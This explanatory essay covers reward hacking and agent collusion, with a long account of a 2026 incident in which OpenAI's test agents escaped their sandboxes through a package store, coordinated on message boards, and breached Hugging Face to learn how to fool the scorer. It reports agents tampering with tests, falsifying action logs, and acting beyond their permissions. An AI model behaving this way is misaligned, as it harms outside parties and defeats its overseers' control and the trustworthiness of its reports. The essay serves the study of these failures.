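# Are reward hacking and agent collusion structural, and when does "safeguard" become a euphemism?

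## What do reward hacking, collusion, safeguard and "structural" mean here?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system that learns from scores does well on the measure its developers chose without doing the task they had in mind. Collusion happens when AI systems working side by side coordinate against the people they act for, without those people's approval. The two occurred together in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Developers respond to such failures with what they call safeguards. Critics reply that the failures are structural, meaning that they will recur however many individual flaws the developers fix. "Safeguard" and "structural" each have several meanings, and two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it was structural.

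### How a score becomes a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns text. Developers first train it to predict writing and then commonly improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights to make outputs like those in high-scoring attempts more probable and outputs like those in low-scoring attempts less probable. This process repeats without recording why an attempt scored well.

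Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual arrangement for programming tasks. The developer takes a version of a real software project from before a bug was fixed, gives the model the bug report, and rewards it if a set of tests passes afterwards. Suppose the bug is in a calendar program that skips 29 February, and one test checks that the day after 28 February 2028 is the 29th. One attempt corrects the leap-year rule, while another changes the expected answer in the test file to 1 March. If the scoring procedure runs the test file as the model left it, both attempts pass and earn the full reward, and the algorithm makes both more probable. Gui lists changing or deleting tests among the known hacks, and notes that training strengthens such behaviour "just as it would reinforce a real solution".

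The passing test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives other examples, with user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and benchmark scores for competence. Some scores are not proxies. The rules of chess define winning, and the designer of a chess program may want nothing else. For most work, though, nobody can write down the aim in full. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, points out that people often cannot say what they expected until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

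How much the gap matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training or search pushes towards higher scores. Under light pressure, a high score usually goes with good work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong pressure drives the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the scoring procedure, where superficial features can dominate the score.

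How a proxy fails depends on how developers build it. A learned reward model is a second neural network, trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction, a single number, becomes the reward, usually less a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Such a network rewards whatever tended to accompany approval, which may be length or a confident tone. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI in which the reward model for a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning them. An automatic check such as a unit test runs the code and reports pass or fail, so it has no learned preferences to exploit, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to write down and ignores how the model got there. Some developers instead use a language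 model as judge, which can weigh more of what the user wanted but has blind spots of its own. *The Verification Horizon* also considers human experts and finds them faithful to the aim and hard to fool, but too slow and expensive to score training at scale.

Reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites image classifiers that were trained on labelled chest scans to recognise pneumonia. They partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Reward hacking does not require an intent to cheat, and nobody would attribute one to these classifiers.

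### Agents and the software around them

A model by itself only returns text. The harness, which Gui defines as the non-learned code around the model, lets it act. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the reply includes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. The loop ends when a reply includes no such request. Model and harness together make an agent. The harness also supplies the system prompt, which consists of standing instructions placed before the user's request and may assign a role or set rules. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but changing a habit in the model's weights takes further training, so it matters whether a failure comes from the prompt or the weights. Gui ran every model in the same harness for this reason.

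Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that this improves performance and gives a person or a program something to review. The reasoning can be blunt, as in a passage Rogero reproduces that an OpenAI model wrote during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

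An agent may also launch and direct other agents, called subagents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, works separately from the main conversation and returns a summary. One built-in type can search code but cannot edit files.

### When coordination is collusion

Coordination alone isn't evidence of collusion, because subagents routinely coordinate with their users' approval. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and the word "unwanted" is what separates it from permitted cooperation. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it. If they exchange messages about the leap-year bug and fix it, that is sanctioned teamwork. It becomes explicit collusion if they agree, perhaps over the same channel and in the same number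 of messages, that the writer will alter the test and the reviewer will approve the change.

Tacit collusion needs no such agreement. It arises when agents' responses to each other sustain a bad outcome. For example, the reviewer lets altered tests through, the writer stops disputing the reviewer's careless comments, and each continues as long as the other does. The standard example is price collusion in markets. In its summary of the report by Reid and colleagues, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes one seller's agent raising a price by a dollar and a rival's agent matching the increase instead of undercutting it. This can happen without either seller intending or ordering it. Price collusion fits the definition of collusion awkwardly because it benefits the sellers at their customers' expense, so the agents are hardly working against the people they act for.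 Economists still call it collusion, and the broader wording of Hammond and colleagues covers it.

Imitation differs from collusion. Suppose a third agent sees that an altered test was accepted and alters its own. Its behaviour depends on what it saw, but no other agent's behaviour depends on what it does, and there is no arrangement to sustain. Reid and colleagues describe a "conformity bias" that draws models trained to be agreeable towards an apparent consensus. Two copies of one model may also alter tests without any contact, because they had the same training. Hammond and colleagues mention a common cause of this kind as one way for agents' decisions to become correlated. Blocking communication between two agents stops collusion that depends on messages, but it doesn't change a habit that both agents learned in training.

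*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion among agents that are supposed to be on the same side. Let *F* be the whole group's score on its assigned task. A coalition of two or more agents counts as collusive, to degree Δ, if its choices lower *F* by at least Δ from what the group reaches in normal operation. Honest mistakes can also meet this definition, which is one reason to read the agents' messages too, as Nakamura and colleagues do. But messages alone can also mislead, because the study found agents that planned in text to collude and then often chose actions that were not collusive, which it calls "collusion on paper".

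### Three senses of "structural"

Some writers use "structural" to mean that a failure follows from optimising any imperfect proxy, whatever the optimiser or algorithm. Such a failure is structural in principle. *The Verification Horizon* takes this view when it calls reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched", and Wang and colleagues treat it as inevitable once developers reduce a rich aim to a simple score. How far mathematics supports this view depends on the formal definition of a hackable proxy. To fix such a failure permanently, a developer would have to make the proxy match the aim everywhere the optimiser can reach. This is possible for small tasks. A checker can confirm that a list is in order and still holds its original items, and if a sorting program can't tamper with the checker, it has little left to exploit. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent checker for good software,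 let alone good advice.

Others mean that today's methods produce the failure and different methods would avoid it. This is structural in method, and it is the most useful way to read an unqualified "structural" because it identifies what a developer would have to change. Gui holds this kind of view, arguing that models cheat on programming tasks because they trained in environments that leaked the answers, which makes the cheating a "learned shortcut". As suggestive evidence, Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks with no leaked answer to find, and nearly all of the models looked for one. But Gui observed finished models and retrained none, so the origin of the habit remains an inference. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to a test. It describes a method that repairs flawed environments during training instead of penalising suspicious outputs, and across 20 controlled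 runs reward hacking fell from 36.9% to 0.06%.

A failure is patchable, rather than structural in method, if a developer can fix a specific defect without changing the method and the failure does not reappear in another form or place (displacement). The line between a patch and a new method is not sharp. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probes training environments for exploits. The developers fix the exploits it finds and rerun it until it finds no more. Each repair is plainly a patch, but a standing procedure for finding and making repairs looks more like a change of method. People who classify that procedure differently will disagree about whether a failure is patchable, even when they have the same evidence.

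In the remaining sense, a failure is structural because of incentives. A remedy exists, but the people who could apply it have commercial or institutional reasons not to. Hammond and colleagues expect the risk of collusion in markets to grow because adaptive trading and pricing systems can make so much money. Something similar may hold inside a laboratory. Rogero reports that shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI patched the holes its agents had been using and went on training, and that the agents found a new way to communicate within days. Pausing was technically possible, whatever the company's reasons for continuing. A failure is patchable in this sense if developers will adopt and keep the fix under existing competition, without a new law or a demand from customers.

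A failure can be structural in one of these senses and patchable in another. The altered test is structural in principle, because it is an instance of a gap that never quite closes. In method, it has a known patch. *Maco-RL* (2026), another account of training agents, reports that its developers isolated the protected test files and restored them, so that a model's edits no longer affected the score. It is not structural in incentives, since no developer profits from leaving the files open. Figures in *The Verification Horizon* suggest that such hardening works, but only to a limited extent. In a hardened environment, attempts in which a Qwen model tampered with the tests succeeded 47% of the time, and attempts in which it retrieved a copy of the solution succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. These are correlations, and a model may tamper mostly when a task is already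 going badly, but they are consistent with hardening having closed one route and left another open.

By contrast, changing the rules can counter price collusion, at least in simple settings. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which a coarser grid of possible prices obstructs collusion between algorithms. The sellers gain if nobody makes such a change.

Published claims sometimes shift from one sense of "structural" to another. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put models into small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect reward instead of going round the course. Neither further training of smaller models on the visible reward nor changes to the prompts or exploration settings fixed the problem, and the paper concludes that reward hacking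 is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. The experiments support only the narrower claim that several variations on one method fail in the same way. One of the four large models completed its laps without being told the goal. When the researchers told another the goal, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, out of roughly 45. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives another reason for caution. The group had more trouble than it expected in producing reward hacking by reinforcement learning, and it found that reward hacking spread across coding problems much more readily in one family of models than in another. That difference is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that optimisation always leads to cheating, and quite compatible with causes in how developers trained each family.

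### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a measure that someone says will make a harmful outcome less likely or less severe. Some safeguards change what the model tends to do. One example is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the score is allowed, so that a successful exploit does not also teach it to disobey. Rogero calls it one of the more successful remedies, though with known gaps and no good explanation of why it works. Other safeguards limit what the model can reach. Examples are the read-only subagent in Claude Code, the restored test files, and the sandbox (a sealed computing environment) in which Gui ran the models without a network connection. A third group detects bad behaviour and stops it, for instance a monitor that reads the chain of thought or the list of commands and halts the run. A monitor that can only file a report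 after the damage fits this group loosely, because it detects the behaviour but does not stop it.

One kind of safeguard cannot replace another. Gui's sandbox held, but agents inside it still probed the blocked network and searched the disk for hidden tests. The sandbox limited their reach but did not change their tendency to cheat, and Gui warns that a looser harness would receive the same requests with less protection. Conversely, a model that rarely cheats may still do great harm when it does, if nothing limits its reach. Reid and colleagues also distinguish safeguards from assurance, their term for checking that the safeguards work. A passed test provides evidence about a safeguard but adds no protection.

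A measure is a safeguard only against particular models in a particular setting. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models grow more capable, and this warning applies to other fixed checks as well. A developer can go on listing a measure as a safeguard after a stronger model has made it ineffective.

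## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

The attack grew out of a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability.

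Most public knowledge of the incident comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the period from the first signs in April to the clean-up in late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

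### A message board nobody had planned

All the sandboxes had the same opening. Agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store, which could reach the internet.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly by using what they had read there. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator's rights over the store, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to that run. The responders recognised that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

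Heavy traffic from the agents then knocked the store offline on 4 July. Security staff discovered the takeover the next day, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know the board existed or what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. The failure to act looks more serious, since employees had seen the behaviour twice and the people who restarted the tests had not heard about it.

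### The attack of 11 to 13 July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. By the afternoon of 8 July some of them were exchanging messages through the rebuilt store by a new method. That night an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started the main board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

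The agents organised themselves quickly. On 9 July an agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to keep out of one another's way, but this did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case arguing that the result "saves hundreds". This was explicit collusion, since the agents used messages to plan together how to defeat a test that OpenAI had told them to take honestly and alone.

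Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They never saw the group achieve its main aim, which was to find a general way to fool the scorer.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it discovered a weakness that let it read internal data from one of the company's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the effort against Hugging Face until then, but the share now rose above 90%. In the afternoon another agent managed to run commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.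 They also copied private test data and used a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company, as a staging post.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, roughly 95% of them copies of the research model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. But most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and those that did had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure therefore measures how readily agents already absorbed in a joint cheating project joined the attack, not how often the model would attack a company on its own.

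The attack weakened early on 12 July, when many agents, including all the chief coordinators the investigators identified, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

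By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Their activity there set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. For about a week, the company had not known that its agents had broken in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It had software for monitoring models' chains of thought but had not run it on these tests.

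### Why the agents went on after they had the answers

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may only be very hard. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or at least 270 tasks, cannot be broken in the intended way. That estimate may be too high, but if it is right, models must have submitted correct flags for dozens of tasks that had no legitimate solution, and this cheating was counted as success.

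Agents set to higher levels of reasoning effort were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI tested a range of levels, some far above what its products offer. Persistence may weaken an agent's restraint, or agents with longer runs may have more time to come across the board. OpenAI's figures do not separate the two explanations.

Within an hour of the main board's creation, an agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task from published information, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. They held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag they hadn't obtained by the intended route. "Believed" here means that they wrote this in their chains of thought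 and then acted on it. The belief was false but reasonable, since their instructions also warned that other routes would fail.

Agents that had already seen a worked-out flag called themselves "poisoned", because their records now contained evidence of it. So, to make cheating look like honest work, the group tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scorer, and falsify the records. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold earlier runs of the test, which could show how the scorer worked, but none of these efforts raised their scores.

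In the terms of the previous section, the agents were trying to satisfy a proxy that did not exist. Expecting a stricter check led to a larger and more harmful cheat instead of discouraging cheating, at least among agents that had no honest way to succeed.

Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons in the chain of thought of each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

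| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, so small differences between rows mean little.

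Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that stopped because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". When a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped took this for authorisation and resumed.

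Some agents declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others took part but refused certain steps. An agent that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines chose not to, but kept using credentials it had no right to. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). Outright refusals must have been few, because fewer than 54 of the 533 established agents failed to join quickly, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

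No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from the training runs that had helped produce the research model and found cheating that training had rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using only comparisons between its own outputs and the library's. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. Cheating became more common over these runs, though most of it was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites.

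Agents also increasingly probed the computers around them. One agent had to set the time shown on a mock social media post to a particular value, but the site had no control for doing so. The agent explored until it found that it could take full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and again earned a reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks like this one, but says that at the scale of its training it cannot easily ensure that every task is solvable as intended.

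The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from training in which agents were allowed to collaborate. The research model was also in training during the weeks when the first message board was open, so its agents may already have had some practice by July.

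These findings are consistent with reinforcement learning strengthening rule-breaking that scored well, but they do not prove that training caused the attack. OpenAI measured trends after tuning its monitor to detect the behaviours seen in July, and it reports no comparison model trained without the rewarded cheating. OpenAI itself says this reinforcement "may have contributed".

### Where the accounts differ, and what outsiders could not examine

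Early press coverage, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described the attack as a theft of test answers. OpenAI's technical report still largely presents it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues disagree. They told Forlini that the main reason for the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer, and they classify about 60% of the 100 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records.

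Their version is more convincing for 11 July, because by then agents on the board had known for more than a day how to produce the answers. OpenAI's version fits the earlier stages better. On 9 July, for instance, the agent that broke into the Modal customer's sandbox was looking for a solved task. The two motives also overlap, since the record of an old run could show both an answer and how the scorer treated it. In a blog post published on the same day as its technical report, OpenAI concedes that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

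Hiding the answers better would stop agents from stealing them, but it would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and want to deceive whoever checks their work.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI states in the technical report that no attempt it saw to falsify records of agents' actions affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them to review. At least 96 of about 1,300, or roughly 7%, showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. OpenAI's graders and monitors may have read a separate record that stayed accurate, but the technical report does not explain this. The false entries the investigators caught were small, obvious trials, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing something already recorded, but they say they could have missed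 subtler changes. In what they read, the agents nearly always wanted to fool the automated scorer and seldom mentioned fooling people, although some attached innocent-looking descriptions to malicious changes submitted to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, whether the planned remedies were adequate, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The investigation also excluded everything after 13 July, including the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The account of training is therefore based only on OpenAI's statements, as is the claim that the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the attack.

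Within those bounds, the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI twice invited them back to study fuller data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it withheld details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say the cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

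Another weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The number of messages comes from simple text searches and is fairly reliable, but the figure of 700 attackers and the table of motives depend on the model's judgement.

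### Freak accident, warning shot or ordinary security failure?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites three contributing factors: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The evidence supports a role for each. Unsolved tasks dominated the board, participation rose with reasoning effort, and at least one agent dropped its objections when a peer told it to go ahead. If the attack needed all three factors, removing any one might have prevented it.

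The word "rare" is harder to defend. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate, and it admits that faulty tasks are difficult to keep out of training. Agents had built message boards in May and June, and about a day after testing resumed they built another on a store that OpenAI had just repaired, which is a case of displacement. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. These cases may have had different causes, but together they make a one-off accident a less likely explanation.

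OpenAI's blog post takes a graver view, calling the incident a "warning shot" showing that capable agents can now get round technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. In July a spokesperson had already told Fortune that it marked "an important moment for AI safety" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it the first cyber attack by autonomous agents and asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

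Some observers distrust this language because it advertises how powerful OpenAI's models are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins describes the company's first announcement as public relations first and an admission of fault second. He may be right about the motive, but the damage at Hugging Face was real. Rao raises a better objection in an essay written with AI assistance, accepting that the agents planned and organised themselves but finding no sign that they invented a final goal of their own. They were still trying to pass the test. The incident is thus only weak evidence that agents will adopt new goals, though it is good evidence that they will do serious harm in pursuit of an assigned one.

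Sceptics see a security failure with familiar causes. Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, argues that OpenAI removed the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks and left a security gap. Salvaggio also objects to treating the 1,200 agents as independent minds, because nearly all of them were one model run many times. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, in Rao's summary, adds that nobody can judge an attacker's skill without considering how well the defenders had secured their systems.

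OpenAI's own chronology supports the sceptics. Many agents shared one login to the package store, staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. But Salvaggio goes too far in saying that OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms. OpenAI ran the test without its filters and with other protections reduced, but Wijk and colleagues understand that neither model was a version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Weak security also explains only how the agents could leave, not why so many did so while writing that they should not. Some of the routes they used were closed until they found weaknesses that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about. The attackers were mostly copies of one model, but that is not reassuring, because a single tendency learned in training could then show up in hundreds of agents at once.

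## Does the mathematics make reward hacking unavoidable?

The claim that reward hacking is structural in principle rests on the idea that optimising any imperfect proxy must eventually go wrong. Several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. "Unavoidable" might mean that every imperfect proxy has a gap that some policy could exploit, or that training will produce a policy that exploits the gap and does serious harm. A proof that the gap exists does not show that training will produce such a policy.

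### When a proxy is hackable

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model. Much of the theory starts from a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. A proxy reward is hackable if some available change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, which is the reward for what the designer wants. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

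Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies available. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might value each clean room, A, B and C, at 1, while the proxy counts only room A. If the robot can switch from cleaning B and C to cleaning only A, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true value falls from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If the robot can only clean nothing, clean A, or clean A and B, the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 1, and the true values are 0, 1 and 2. No switch among these three policies raises one number and lowers the other, so the same proxy is unhackable. A more capable system has more policies open to it, which can make an unhackable proxy hackable.

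Proxies that look reasonable can fail this test by a small margin. If rooms A, B and C are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If C is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning A and B then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning C alone, 2 to 1, but A and B together are worth 2.5 while C is worth 3.

### Rich and finite sets of policies

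A robot that can act at random has many more policies. Each room is again worth 1, and the proxy counts A and B but not C. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, because raising the proxy adds at least 1 to the true value and neglecting C subtracts at most 1. But a robot that can act at random could switch from always cleaning only C to cleaning A half the time and nothing else. The proxy would rise from 0 to 0.5 while the true value fell from 1 to 0.5.

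Skalse and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy (in mathematical terms, the set of policies contains an open subset), a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same.

The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its "visit counts", meaning how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so each reward function has a fixed uphill direction in this space. If the proxy's uphill direction differs at all from the true reward's, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not prevent this, because that set also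 contains small variations in every direction.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without rating them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. Two policies always lie on a line, and a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them backwards or tie them. With three policies that are not on one line, a proxy can tie two and still separate them from the third. In the example of nothing, A, or A and B, the proxy that counts only A ties two policies that the true reward separates, but it is unhackable because it never reverses a pair.

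Strictly speaking, the more hopeful theorem applies to language models, even though their almost continuous output probabilities suggest the impossibility result. A computer stores a network's weights as a finite number of digits, so the network can follow only finitely many policies. But the theorem is of little help to a developer, because its proof finds the unhackable proxy by starting from the true reward and altering it until some policies tie. A developer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy. With so many policies, a proxy chosen without that knowledge will very probably reverse the true reward's ranking of at least one pair.

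### Measuring against a starting point

One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable under this definition, however small the loss. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a weaker definition in 2025, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates and builds on it. Under the 2025 definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the reference policy.

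Suppose the reference robot cleans each of the three rooms half the time, for an average true value of 1.5. A proxy that counts only A has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true value over this behaviour. After training, one robot always cleans A and still cleans B and C half the time each. Its true value averages 2, so it has not hacked the proxy. Another robot always cleans A and never cleans B or C. It gets the same perfect proxy score, but it has hacked the proxy because its true value has fallen from 1.5 to 1.

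The change in true reward depends on how training alters the behaviour that the proxy ignores. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this change, which falls as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy in ways that do not raise the proxy. For the robot that changed only its treatment of A, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.5, which is exactly what the robot achieved. For the robot that abandoned B and C, the bound allows a loss of up to about 1.2, and the actual loss was 0.5.

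The guarantee requires the developer to know the correlation, even though the true reward is hidden. It also covers only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. For other actions, the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee in effect stops applying when an agent invents a new kind of action, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a package store into a message board.

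### What happens as pressure rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a proxy for it is optimised. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers, then tracked the gold reward while optimising for the smaller models' scores.

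One of their two methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. To measure how far this moves the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new policy than under the old one, then average over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-*n* the result is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed the curve

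*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and the starting policy's reward is zero. The α term represents the initial benefit of optimisation, and the β term represents damage that grows with the square of the distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward climbs to 2.5 at *d* = 5, returns to zero at *d* = 10 and is negative after that. The proxy score rises throughout.

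Between 5 and 10 on this curve, each further step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But the model is still better in this range than it was before training, so under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins only beyond 10. People who agree about the curve could therefore disagree about where the hacking began.

With these values of α and β, which are only illustrative, best-of-*n* would need about 200 billion answers to each question to reach the peak. The formula itself has better support, since Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000. It is still a pattern in experiments rather than a theorem, and it depends on the optimization method. Under reinforcement learning, the best fit was *d*(α − β log *d*), and the policy moved much further in KL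 terms for the same improvement, so the same *d* does not mean the same optimization pressure under both methods. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, so the decline does not require a separate reward model.

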